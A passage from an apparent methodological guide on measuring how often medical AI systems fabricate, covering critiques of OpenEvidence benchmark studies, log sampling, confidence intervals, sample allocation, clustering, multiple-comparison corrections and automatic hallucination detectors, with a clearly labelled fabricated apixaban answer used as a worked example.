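Newer versions are a less convincing explanation. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models in the *Nature Medicine* study, and Feng and colleagues tested it too. Gemini beat OpenEvidence in one study and lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two studies, since the company updates it continuously and gives no version number.

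The selection of raters could also have affected the results. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians on behalf of Feng and colleagues, and 149, about one in 80, completed the evaluation. Roughly half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 points among the others, so familiarity with it may have widened the lead but can't account for all of it.

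OpenEvidence had a commercial interest in the result. It helped design the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and the statistician who analysed the ratings did not know which system was which. These safeguards protect the analysis better than they protect the choice of questions and raters, which the company handled.

The *Nature Medicine* study has a different weakness. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that UpToDate called the study's sample limited and impossible to reproduce. UpToDate had an obvious motive to criticise the study, because its own clinical tool also did badly. But Spichak confirms that the researchers released only their scoring guide and some sample questions, so outsiders can't check whether the full set favoured one kind of tool.

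Neither ranking measures how often a model fabricates. To find out how often OpenEvidence invents a dose, a hospital would have to count invented doses, preferably in answers to its own staff's questions.

### What the 620 questions can and cannot represent

The OpenEvidence questions are still a valuable public resource, and other researchers already reuse them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for example, tested eight models on all 620. A team without logs might reasonably use them too, provided it knows how the set was put together.

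Feng and colleagues started from more than seven million queries that physicians submitted in one week of June 2026. They excluded follow-up questions, queries in languages other than English, queries with possible identifying information, and tasks such as translation and documentation. They then took 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half with information about a patient and half without. The final set consists of the 620 questions that at least one physician rated.

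Taking equal numbers of questions from each specialty is a good way to compare specialties, but it discards their shares of traffic. The even split between questions with and without patient details is also a design choice. A single overall rate across all 620 questions therefore describes a mixture that no service receives. Estimating the rate for OpenEvidence's users would require knowing how many of their queries fall into each group and accounting for which questions the physicians happened to rate.

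The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite every question to avoid publishing what users had typed. They told it to keep the meaning and change only very minor details. The published examples are mostly tidy sentences, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?", whereas a doctor in a hurry might have typed three words. If untidy questions cause more fabrications, the rewritten set will give too low a rate.

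### Questions written to make a system fail

An adversarial prompt is a question written to provoke a failure. A study from Mount Sinai, for instance, gave six models 300 short patient descriptions with planted false details. The failure rate in such a test measures how often a model goes wrong when the input contains a planted falsehood. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a team would also need to know how often real users include such falsehoods, which the test doesn't measure.

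In the orthodontic audit by Allaf and Ozcan, 45% of the questions contained an invented element, and the overall rate of hallucinations that could change treatment was 13.0%. The rate was 26.7% for questions with an invented element and 1.8% for those without. If only 1% of real questions contained one and these separate rates stayed the same, the overall rate for the same models would be 0.01 × 26.7% + 0.99 × 1.8%, or about 2.0%.

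*MHB*, a larger adversarial set, has the same limitation and others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert traps into HealthBench conversations and write misleading questions about published case reports. Sixty physicians in China reviewed the results. One trap asked about a tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist. Another changed an earlier assistant reply to blame severe chest pain and sweating on stress, and the user then asked how best to rest.

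Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest reported hallucination rate, 29.1%, and Qwen3 had the highest, 59.0%. Each of the 4,695 test items came with about four criteria, and the rate is the share of all criteria that a model failed. Some criteria concerned omissions, so in the tumour example an answer could reject the invented index and still fail a criterion by not discussing kidney function. The 29.1% therefore does not measure how many answers contained a fabrication or how often one would occur in practice.

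The generating model determined the mix of traps by choosing ones to suit each conversation. Factual traps appeared in 3,108 items and outdated knowledge in only 96, but this doesn't mean outdated advice is rare. Even the models' ranking depended on the mix. Claude did best on the conversations, with 16.5% against Gemini's 35.7%, while Gemini did slightly better on the case reports, with 32.3% against 34.6%. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the six models tested.

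Adversarial sets are useful for other purposes. Lu and colleagues found that invented medical entities and invented sources caused trouble for most models in the conversations, which helps a developer know where to look. A fixed set also lets a developer check whether a repair worked, because the new version is tested on the same cases as the old one. Some failures are too rare to study in any other way. If one user in 50,000 asks about a drug that doesn't exist, a random sample of a few thousand questions will probably contain no such case.

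### Drawing the sample

The procedure below assumes the team has access to the system's logs. A separate calculation determines how many questions to draw from each topic.

1. **Define the population.** Choose a period long enough to include ordinary variation, such as three months, and list every question that the intended users asked. If the map excludes translation or letter-writing, record what share of the traffic that removes. Keep repeated questions, because 500 people asking the same thing should count 500 times.
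2. **Draw at random within groups.** Sort the questions by their automatic topic and type labels, then take a random sample from each group. Record how many questions the group contained and how many the team drew.
3. **Take the conversation as well as the question.** "And in pregnancy?" means nothing without the messages before it. Earlier replies matter too, since a system may build on its own mistake, as in the chest pain example.
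4. **Replace whatever could identify a patient.** Do this inside the organisation's own secure systems, before any outside reviewer or model sees the text.
5. **Leave everything else as the user typed it.** Do not correct the spelling, complete the question or remove irrelevant details.
6. **Add rare, high-harm questions as a separate group.** Report their results in a separate table and leave them out of the overall rate.

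With the counts from the second step, the team can sample a risky topic heavily without distorting the overall rate. Suppose the system from the first section receives 9,000 questions on topic A and 1,000 on topic B. The team draws 300 from A and finds six fabricated answers, then draws 200 from B and finds 30. Dividing 36 by 500 gives 7.2%, which is far too high because B is 40% of the sample but only 10% of the traffic. Each sampled question on A represents 30 in the logs, and each one on B represents five. The weighted estimate is therefore (6 × 30 + 30 × 5) / 10,000, or 3.3%.

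Errors in the automatic labels make the estimates less precise but don't bias them. If a reviewer later decides that a question drawn from group A belongs to topic B, the question counts toward topic B in the results but still stands for 30 questions, because its weight depends on how the team sampled group A.

Removing identifiers takes more than deleting names, because a question with no name in it can still identify someone, for example by combining a rare disease, an exact age and a small town. Qiu and colleagues built software to detect sensitive information and found it in 2.68% of physicians' prompts, or nearly 2,900, mostly in writing and editing tasks. The sample is much smaller than the full log, so a person can read every question in it after software has screened it.

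Replacing an identifier is better than discarding the question. A message that includes a name or an admission date is probably about a particular patient, and such questions may require more reasoning than a request for a general fact. The team can substitute another name and move all the dates by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. It should keep any detail that affects the answer, such as an infant's age in weeks, which may determine a dose. It can often replace an adult's exact age with a range.

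Spelling can also affect the answer. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and hydralazine lowers blood pressure, so a user who types something halfway between them may get a confident answer about the wrong drug. A team that corrects the spelling first will never see this failure. Questions with missing context should also be left as users wrote them. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) removed clinical details from the OpenEvidence questions as a test condition. That is a fair way to find out how models respond to vague questions, but a map of hallucination rates needs questions that leave out the same details real users do, and as often.

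Recorded conversations may include replies from an older version of the system. The current version might have answered differently, which could have led the user to ask something else. The simplest policy is to replay each conversation as it happened and use recent logs, so that few replies come from an outdated version.

High-harm questions need their own group because a random sample will contain few of them. If suicidal thoughts appeared in 0.39% of a system's questions, as they did in the six benchmarks, 1,000 random questions would include about four. The team can search the logs for more, or ask clinicians to write some about subjects such as overdoses and doses for newborn babies. Neither set has valid weights, because questions found by searching for particular words have no known probability of selection and questions written by clinicians did not come from users. If the automatic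 labels already pick out crisis questions as a group, the team can draw extra ones from that group at random, and these have known weights and can count towards the overall rate.

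## How many questions does each topic need?

Measuring a 5% fabrication rate to within two percentage points requires about 456 questions on that topic. The largest topic in the mental health study, *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, had 348 questions.

### The interval around a measured rate

A measured rate differs from the true rate by chance, because another sample would contain different questions. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The usual method starts with the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance difference:

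standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of questions. The interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting such standard errors with every language model evaluation.

In the mental health study, Llama 3.3 hallucinated in 19 of 174 answers about medication, or 10.9%. The standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.3% to 15.6%.

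Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the formula does worse near the ends of that range, where fabrication rates usually lie. With 100 questions and a true rate of 5%, the intervals contain the true rate only about 88% of the time.

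They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For medication, the limits are 7.1% and 16.4%, so the true rate could be anywhere from just above the study's overall rate of 6.5% to two and a half times that rate.

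Miller's advice is sound for large evaluations, and he suggests at least 1,000 questions for new ones. A single topic will rarely have that many, so the Wilson interval is the better default for each topic's hallucination rate.

### No hallucinations in 98 answers

Llama 3.3 did not hallucinate in any of its 98 answers on administrative and legal concerns. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were known exactly.

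A better approach is to find the highest true rate that could plausibly produce a clean sample. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that all *n* answers are free of hallucinations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 3%, the chance of 98 clean answers is 0.97⁹⁸, or about 5%, so the upper 95% limit is about 3%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. This limit is one-sided, while an exact two-sided 95% interval would reach 3.7%, so a team should state which kind it reports.

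Drug safety researchers often use the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. These subgroups resemble the topics on a map. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* discusses a formula that allows other confidence levels. For 98 clean answers, the 99% limit is about 4.6%.

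*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and says readers should also ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. For example, reviewers who check only an answer's references will miss invented doses no matter how many answers they read.

The zero also doesn't show that administrative questions are the safest topic. If the true rate were 2%, 98 answers would still have a 14% chance of containing no hallucinations. Questions on identity and self-perception had four hallucinations in 184 answers, with an interval from 0.8% to 5.5%, so either topic could have the lower true rate.

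### Sample sizes for different aims

The same formulas can be turned around to find the number of questions for a given aim.

| Aim | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a 5% rate to within 5 points | 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.05² | 73 |
| Measure a 5% rate to within 2 points | 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² | 456 |
| Rule out a rate above 1% | 3 / 0.01, with no fabrications found | 300 |
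| Tell a 3% rate from a 6% rate | (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.03² | About 750 in each topic |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The usual formula, which gives the figure of 73, also underestimates how many are needed. If four of 73 answers contained a fabrication, the Wilson interval would run from 2.2% to 13.3%, so the topic could be fairly safe or very unsafe.

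Ruling out a rate above 1% is harder than the figure of 300 suggests, because 300 questions are enough only if none of them produces a fabrication. Even a topic with a true rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of meeting that condition.

The last row gives 80% power: if the true rates were 3% and 6%, the difference would be statistically significant 80% of the time. With 174 questions in each topic, the size of the medication group, power would fall to about 27%. Miller reduces the number of questions needed to compare two models by asking both the same questions, but this method can't be used to compare two topics because they have no questions in common.

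### The cost of a full grid

A map with 20 topics and six question types has 120 cells. Measuring a 5% rate to within five percentage points in every cell would take 8,760 questions, and measuring it to within two points would take 54,720. At ten minutes per answer, reviewing the larger set would take more than 9,000 hours.

There may not be enough questions either. A system that receives 10,000 questions a month averages 83 per cell, so an average cell would take more than five months to reach 456. A cell with 0.1% of the traffic would take almost four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the system by then.

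A team can check every answer in a rare cell. If the cell received 40 questions last quarter, checking all 40 answers gives that quarter's rate with no sampling error, but that rate is still an uncertain guide to next quarter, when users will ask different questions. Miller's formulas treat the questions as a sample from a much larger unseen population, which is the right assumption for a map that people will use to judge future answers.

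Most teams should settle for precise rates by topic and by question type, plus a few high-risk combinations of the two chosen in advance. The same questions can serve both breakdowns. For example, 456 questions in each of 20 topics make 9,120 in total, or an average of 1,520 for each of the six types.

### Dividing the questions among topics

Once a team knows how many questions it can afford, it has to decide how to divide them. Let *n* be the total, *C* the number of topics, *w* a topic's traffic share and *p* its expected fabrication rate. Three standard formulas give the number for each topic:

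- Proportional allocation: n × w
- Equal allocation: n / C
- Neyman allocation: n × w√(p(1 − p)) / (the sum of w√(p(1 − p)) over all topics)

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall rate for a fixed number of questions. It assigns more questions to topics that are common or have rates closer to 50%, because these topics contribute more to the uncertainty of the overall rate.

The table below applies these formulas to 1,200 questions on three hypothetical topics. Topic A has 80% of the traffic and a 2% fabrication rate, B has 18% and a 4% rate, and C has 2% and a 10% rate. The margins are 1.96 standard errors, in percentage points. The last row averages the question counts from proportional and equal allocation. Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, attribute this compromise to Costa, Satorra and Ventura.

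| Allocation | Questions on A, B, C | Margin for overall rate | Margin for A | Margin for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 960, 216, 24 | ±0.88 | ±0.9 | ±12.0 |
| Neyman | 877, 276, 47 | ±0.87 | ±0.9 | ±8.6 |
| Equal | 400, 400, 400 | ±1.15 | ±1.4 | ±2.9 |
| Halfway | 680, 308, 212 | ±0.93 | ±1.1 | ±4.0 |

Neyman allocation is the best of the four for the overall rate, but it gives topic C only 47 questions. A clinician learns very little about C from a rate of 10% with a margin of 8.6 points. C gets so few questions because it produces only 2% of the answers, so even a large error in its rate barely changes the overall rate. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* describes the same problem in general-purpose surveys, which often lack precision for the subgroups that interest their users.

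Neyman allocation's advantage over proportional allocation is also tiny here. The advantage depends on how much √(p(1 − p)) varies between topics (Zuev, 2013, *Math 408, Lecture 9-10*). The fabrication rate is five times as high in C as in A, but √(p(1 − p)) only about doubles, from 0.14 to 0.30. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, simulated the related problem of choosing which machine-scored texts people should score again, and also found only a modest improvement over proportional allocation.

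Neyman allocation also requires an estimate of each topic's rate before the study begins. Keto and Pahkinen suggest taking it from earlier research or a small preliminary sample. If a preliminary sample contained no fabrications on a topic, the estimate would be *p* = 0, and the formula would assign that topic no questions. A team using the formula should therefore set a minimum value for *p*, such as 1%.

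The halfway design is a good choice for most maps. Compared with proportional allocation, it cuts C's margin by two thirds and widens the overall margin by only 0.05 points.

A team can also start with the precision it wants. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) describes a method for finding the smallest sample that meets a precision target for every group and for the whole population. In the example, 638 questions on A, 201 on B and 216 on C would be enough to measure every topic to within four points and the overall rate to within one. The total, 1,055 questions, is smaller than in any design in the table.

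A team that doesn't allocate questions in proportion to traffic has to weight each topic's rate by its traffic share to get the overall rate. With equal allocation, dividing all fabrications by all questions would give 5.3%, more than double the correct 2.5%. Weighting removes this bias, but an equal design would still need about 2,040 questions to match the proportional design's margin of error for the overall rate.

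### Partial pooling

Even a good allocation will leave some cells with too few questions for a useful rate. A hierarchical model can improve these estimates by assuming that the cells' true rates are scattered around a common average. It then pulls each cell's measured rate toward that average, an adjustment called partial pooling. In a simple version:

pooled rate = (y + d × m) / (n + d)

Here *y* is the number of fabrications in the cell, *n* is its number of questions and *m* is the average rate. The pull toward the average is as strong as if the cell had *d* extra questions with an exactly average rate. The model estimates *d* from the data. If the cells differ no more than chance would explain, *d* is very large and every pooled rate is close to the average. If they differ widely, *d* is small and each pooled rate is close to the cell's own rate.

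A rough fit to the mental health table gives a *d* of about 90 and an average of 6.4%. The estimated hallucination rate for medication falls from 10.9% to 9.4%, while the estimate for administrative and legal concerns rises from 0% to about 3%. The second change is larger because that topic has fewer questions and its original rate is further from the average. A true rate of 3% is more believable than zero for a model that hallucinated on all nine other topics.

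Pooled rates are usually closer to the truth on average, especially in small cells, where chance causes much of the variation. But pooling can hide a dangerous cell. Suppose one cell has nine hallucinations in 29 answers, or 31%. With the same *d* and average, the map would show a pooled rate of 12.4%. If the cell's true rate is 31%, perhaps because the system invents doses for newborns, the pooled rate understates the risk by more than half.

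A more detailed model can reduce this problem by pulling each cell toward a prediction based on its topic and question type. The estimate for paediatric dose questions would then draw on other paediatric questions and on dose questions in other topics. The model would still understate a risk that arises only from the combination of topic and question type. A map that uses pooling should therefore show the raw counts beside the pooled rates, and the team should collect more questions for any high-risk cell with a high raw rate.

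Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The test somewhat favoured this model because they had generated the data from a model of the same kind. Data from real topics may not fit its assumptions.

Before drawing the sample, a team should decide whether to pool results across topics. Keto and Pahkinen compared ways of dividing a sample among areas, using a Finnish register of apartments for sale. Estimates for individual areas were most accurate when the sample was divided to suit the pooled estimates they planned to use.

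### Repeated answers and multiple claims

The calculations so far assume that observations are independent. Five answers to the same question are not independent, because a question that causes one fabrication is more likely to cause another. The same applies to 20 claims in one answer. Treating such groups, or clusters, as independent makes the interval too narrow.

The design effect measures how much information clustering loses. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula:

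design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

In this formula, *m* is the average number of observations per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. This ranges from the full number of observations when ρ is 0 to the number of clusters when ρ is 1.

Suppose a team asks 100 questions five times each. If the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, as in an example Miller gives, ρ is one third. The design effect is then 2.33, so the 500 answers provide about as much information as 214 independent ones. Checking one answer to each of 500 different questions would take the same effort and provide more than twice as much information.

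Repeated answers are still useful on rare topics, where the logs contain few questions. The team should average the results for each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording. A lower temperature might make repeated answers agree more often, but it also changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

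The same correction applies to claims. If 500 answers contain 20 claims each and 2% of the claims are fabricated, the uncorrected margin is 0.27 points. With a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the margin becomes 0.47 points. Design effects in real tests can be larger. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the passages made the standard error three times as large, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions.

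In Linardon and colleagues' comparison of invented citations, each of the six texts is a cluster. With a rough correction, a ρ of just 0.05 would raise the p-value from 0.001 to about 0.06. Even the corrected value is unreliable with so few texts, since *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard corrections.

Software can handle unequal clusters without relying on a single value of ρ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the data and recalculates the result each time. The spread of those results shows the uncertainty.

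According to *GYROval*, whether similar questions call for a correction depends on how researchers drew the sample, not just on whether the questions are correlated. If a team draws individual questions at random from a large log, it can usually ignore that two came from the same doctor. If it draws 50 doctors and takes all their questions, it needs to correct for clustering by doctor.

### False alarms across many cells

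A map with 120 cells will seem to show dangerous and safe areas by chance, even if the true fabrication rate is the same everywhere. Suppose that rate is 5% and the team checks 30 answers in each cell. There is an 85% chance that at least one cell will have five or more fabrications, a measured rate of 17% or higher, and about 26 cells will have none.

Significance tests alone don't solve this problem. Testing each of 120 identical cells at the usual 5% level would produce about six false alarms. Comparing every pair of 20 topics involves 190 tests and would produce about nine or ten.

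*evalci* offers two common corrections, both of which start by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With 120 tests, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the p-value at rank *i* with 0.05 × *i*/120, finds the last one that meets its limit, and flags every cell up to that point. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged cells should be false alarms.

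Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0011, 0.0015 and 0.004, and the rest are much larger. Holm's method flags only the first cell, because the second p-value, 0.0006, is above its limit of 0.00042. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first four, because the fourth p-value, 0.0015, is below its limit of 0.00167, while the fifth, 0.004, is above its limit of 0.00208.

Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice when a flag only prompts further checking, since a false alarm then does little harm and a missed problem could hurt patients. Holm's method makes more sense if a flag would lead the developer to block a whole subject. Either correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it decided not to report.

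Stricter tests also require more questions. If the comparison of 3% with 6% were one of 120, and the team divided the 5% significance level equally among them, the team would need about 1,800 questions per topic instead of 750.

Most teams can ask fewer questions by using the first sample to find suspicious cells and then testing only those with new questions. The new sample also corrects a bias in the original rates. Teams select a cell partly because its measured rate is high, and luck usually accounts for some of that. If a cell with five fabrications in 30 answers has only ten in the next 200, the best estimate for the map is 5%, the rate from the new questions.

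## How are likely fabrications flagged automatically?

Clinicians would need thousands of hours to check every answer used to map hallucination rates on a large scale, so teams use automatic detectors to choose which answers to review first. A detector can check an answer's claims against evidence, look up its citations, compare it with other answers to the same question, or use a second language model to evaluate it. All four methods miss some fabrications, and when fabrications are rare, most of the flags can be wrong.

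Suppose a doctor asks what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, to prescribe for atrial fibrillation, and the system gives this answer:

> The dose is 10 mg twice a day for the first week, then 5 mg twice a day. Patients aged 80 or over who weigh 60 kg or less take 2.5 mg twice a day instead. In a 2021 trial by Hartley and colleagues, the higher starting dose halved the risk of stroke in the first month.

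The 5 mg and 2.5 mg doses are correct. The starting dose is fabricated, because the drug label lists that dose for blood clots in the legs or lungs but lists no starting dose for atrial fibrillation. The trial is also fabricated.

### Checking claims against evidence

The standard version of claim checking comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. A language model splits the answer into short statements with one piece of information each. A program then searches a chosen source for relevant passages, and a model decides whether they support each statement. The sample answer contains five claims:

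1. Patients with atrial fibrillation start apixaban at 10 mg twice a day for a week.
2. They then take 5 mg twice a day.
3. Patients aged 80 or over who weigh 60 kg or less take 2.5 mg twice a day.
4. Hartley and colleagues ran a trial of the starting dose in 2021.
5. The higher starting dose halved the risk of stroke in the first month.

The FActScore is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Here the drug label supports the second and third of the five claims, so the score is 2/5, or 40%. For a hallucination map, one unsupported claim is enough to flag the answer.

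Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. Their automatic version estimated each model's average score with an error of less than 2%. Its verdicts on individual claims could be wrong more often than that, because wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones cancel out in an average.

The score also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies but less well for medicine, where guidelines conflict and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication date.

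Answers with high scores can also contain fabrications. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 8,573 biomedical questions in 29 categories, and GPT-4o scored about 94%. At that rate, an answer with 20 claims would contain about one false claim on average.

Splitting medical answers into claims is harder than splitting biographies. The sample answer never mentions atrial fibrillation, because the doctor's question already did. If the splitting model is given only the answer, the first claim becomes "Start apixaban at 10 mg twice a day for a week". The fabrication would then pass the check, because the label supports that dose for blood clots.

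*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) addressed such problems by giving the splitting model the surrounding text, instructions for medical answers and examples. The researchers checked the claims from three chatbot answers by hand and found that 14 of the 75 claims produced by FActScore's method were valid, compared with 28 of the 39 produced by MedScore's. Three answers are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large. The final score varied significantly with the splitting method, the source and the model. The source also had to be chosen carefully, because searches of Wikipedia sometimes returned the plots of medical films and television programmes.

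In 2026, Farrow and colleagues tested claim checking on 380 answers to HealthBench questions. A language model had inserted one error into each answer. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, turned every claim into a web search and judged the results. It flagged the inserted error in 78% of the answers, but it also flagged the original text in 55% of cases. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those flags may have been correct.

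False alarms are likely in any long answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 48% of 32-claim answers that are entirely sound.

### Checking citations

A program that checks citations has to determine whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the sentence. For the sample answer, it would search a bibliographic database such as PubMed for a 2021 apixaban trial by Hartley, find no match, and flag the citation.

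Now suppose Hartley had published a real apixaban trial that year, but in patients with clots in their legs. The citation would pass the existence test. The program would then have to retrieve the paper and use a language model to compare it with the sentence. The model should reject the citation, because the trial did not address stroke in atrial fibrillation. A checker needs both steps because, as SourceCheckup found, a valid link does not guarantee that the source supports the claim.

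A source with no database record may still be real, because databases may not include hospital protocols, drug labels or very recent papers. The support test is also harder to apply to paywalled papers, because the checker may have access only to the abstract.

Looking sources up is still much safer than asking a model whether it recognises them. When Farrow and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to identify invented evidence without a search, it flagged 91% of the answers that contained any. They then replaced the invented studies in 40 of these answers with real ones. GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of the 30 answers with studies published after 2024, and eight of the ten with older studies. It dismissed one real study because it said 2026 was in the future.

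Citation checking covers only claims that have a citation. The invented starting dose in the sample answer has no citation of its own, so the checker would have nothing to flag without the answer's last sentence.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used this idea in a measure called semantic entropy, which describes how much repeated answers disagree in meaning. For the apixaban example, it works as follows:

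1. Ask the same system "What is the starting dose of apixaban in atrial fibrillation?" ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "5 mg twice a day" and "5 mg every 12 hours" belong together.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, and flag the answer if it is above a chosen limit.

The formula is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln(pₖ)

Here *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. If five of ten answers are 5 mg twice a day, three are 10 mg and two are 2.5 mg, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If all ten answers differ, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30.

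If all ten answers give 10 mg twice a day for the first week, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A falsehood repeated every time therefore gets the same score as a well-known fact. This could easily happen with the sample answer, because the model may have learned the starting dose from text about blood clots and may apply it to atrial fibrillation every time.

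The method seems better suited to catching invented details that the model has no particular reason to repeat. If asked for the trial again, the model might name Hartley, then Meyer, then Okafor. Answers can also disagree without any fabrication. If two treatments are equally good, a model may recommend each half the time, which gives an entropy of 0.69.

Long answers take more work to check because two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. The team has to split each answer into claims and turn each claim into a separate question. If an answer has five claims and the model answers each question ten times, checking it requires 50 new answers.

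### Asking a model to judge

The simplest detector is a model judge, a language model that reads the question and answer and decides whether the answer contains a hallucination. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability and is included in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. Its 10,000 questions and their correct answers come from PubMedQA, a set based on biomedical research papers, and a language model wrote a plausible false answer to each question. A false answer is labelled "hard" if it fooled all three smaller models used for screening, "medium" if it fooled two and "easy" if it fooled one.

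The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores. F1 combines the share of false answers that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Difficulty | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.844 | 0.947 |
| Medium | 0.758 | 0.880 |
| Hard | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| All | 0.737 | 0.877 |

If half the answers were false, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67. Without the reference text, GPT-4o scored lower than that on the hard answers. The reference text helped at every difficulty level, but it contained the knowledge needed to answer the question, and a deployed detector would first have to find such a passage.

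When Pandit and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "not sure", its F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers. Reviewers would have had to judge the rest.

MedHallu is a poor guide to fabrication specifically, because about 76% of its false answers misinterpret the question and only 0.5% invent evidence. A smaller model, Qwen2-7B, classified answers with invented evidence correctly more often (76.6%) than incomplete answers (54%), but the whole set contained only about 50 answers with invented evidence.

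Judges often work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. For the apixaban question, a rubric might award points for giving 5 mg twice a day and for saying when to reduce the dose. The sample answer would earn points for both, and it would lose none for the invented starting dose unless the rubric included a penalty for it.

Farrow and colleagues found this problem in three medical benchmarks. They had judges score each answer with and without an inserted error. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 gave both versions the same score in 58% of pairs and scored the version with the error higher in 11%. On HealthBench Professional, a related set for clinicians, GPT-5.4 gave equal scores in 89%. Equal scores were still the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded the HealthBench answers.

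The rubrics did much better on errors that their writers could anticipate. When the inserted error was advice to wait despite urgent symptoms, the original scored higher on the HealthBench rubric in 73% of pairs. But 95% of answers with invented evidence and 72% of those with a wrong dose had no question-specific criterion covering the error.

They also tried criteria that named the type of error to look for. The table compares the share of inserted errors each method caught on HealthBench.

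| Inserted error | Ordinary rubric | Criterion naming the error | Claim check with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 20% | 31% | 83% |
| Wrong threshold | 16% | 17% | 61% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 91% | 100% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The ordinary rubric was counted as catching an error if the altered answer scored lower than the original, but a real system has no error-free original for comparison. The claim check was tested on only about 36 answers for each error, all of which the ordinary rubric had missed. It also flagged more than half of the originals, whereas these three named criteria flagged fewer than 2%. For invented evidence, even that low figure is misleading, because the same criterion often rejected real studies when an answer cited them.

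Claim checking looks like the best of the three for invented doses, provided that people review the flags.

### How many flags are right?

Three numbers describe a detector's performance:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of fabricated answers that it flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound answers that it leaves unflagged.
- **The share of correct flags**, also called precision, is the proportion of flagged answers that do contain a fabrication.

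The share of correct flags depends on how common fabrications are as well as on the detector. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and fabrication rate *r*, it is:

share of correct flags = s × r / (s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r))

The table shows how a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity performs on 1,000 answers. Those rates are better than most of the results above.

| Fabrication rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of correct flags |
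|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

At a 1% fabrication rate, the detector still catches nine of the ten fabrications in 1,000 answers. Reviewers must read 108 flagged answers to find them, which is much less work than reading all 1,000. Counting every flagged answer as a fabrication would make the map show a rate of 10.8% instead of 1%.

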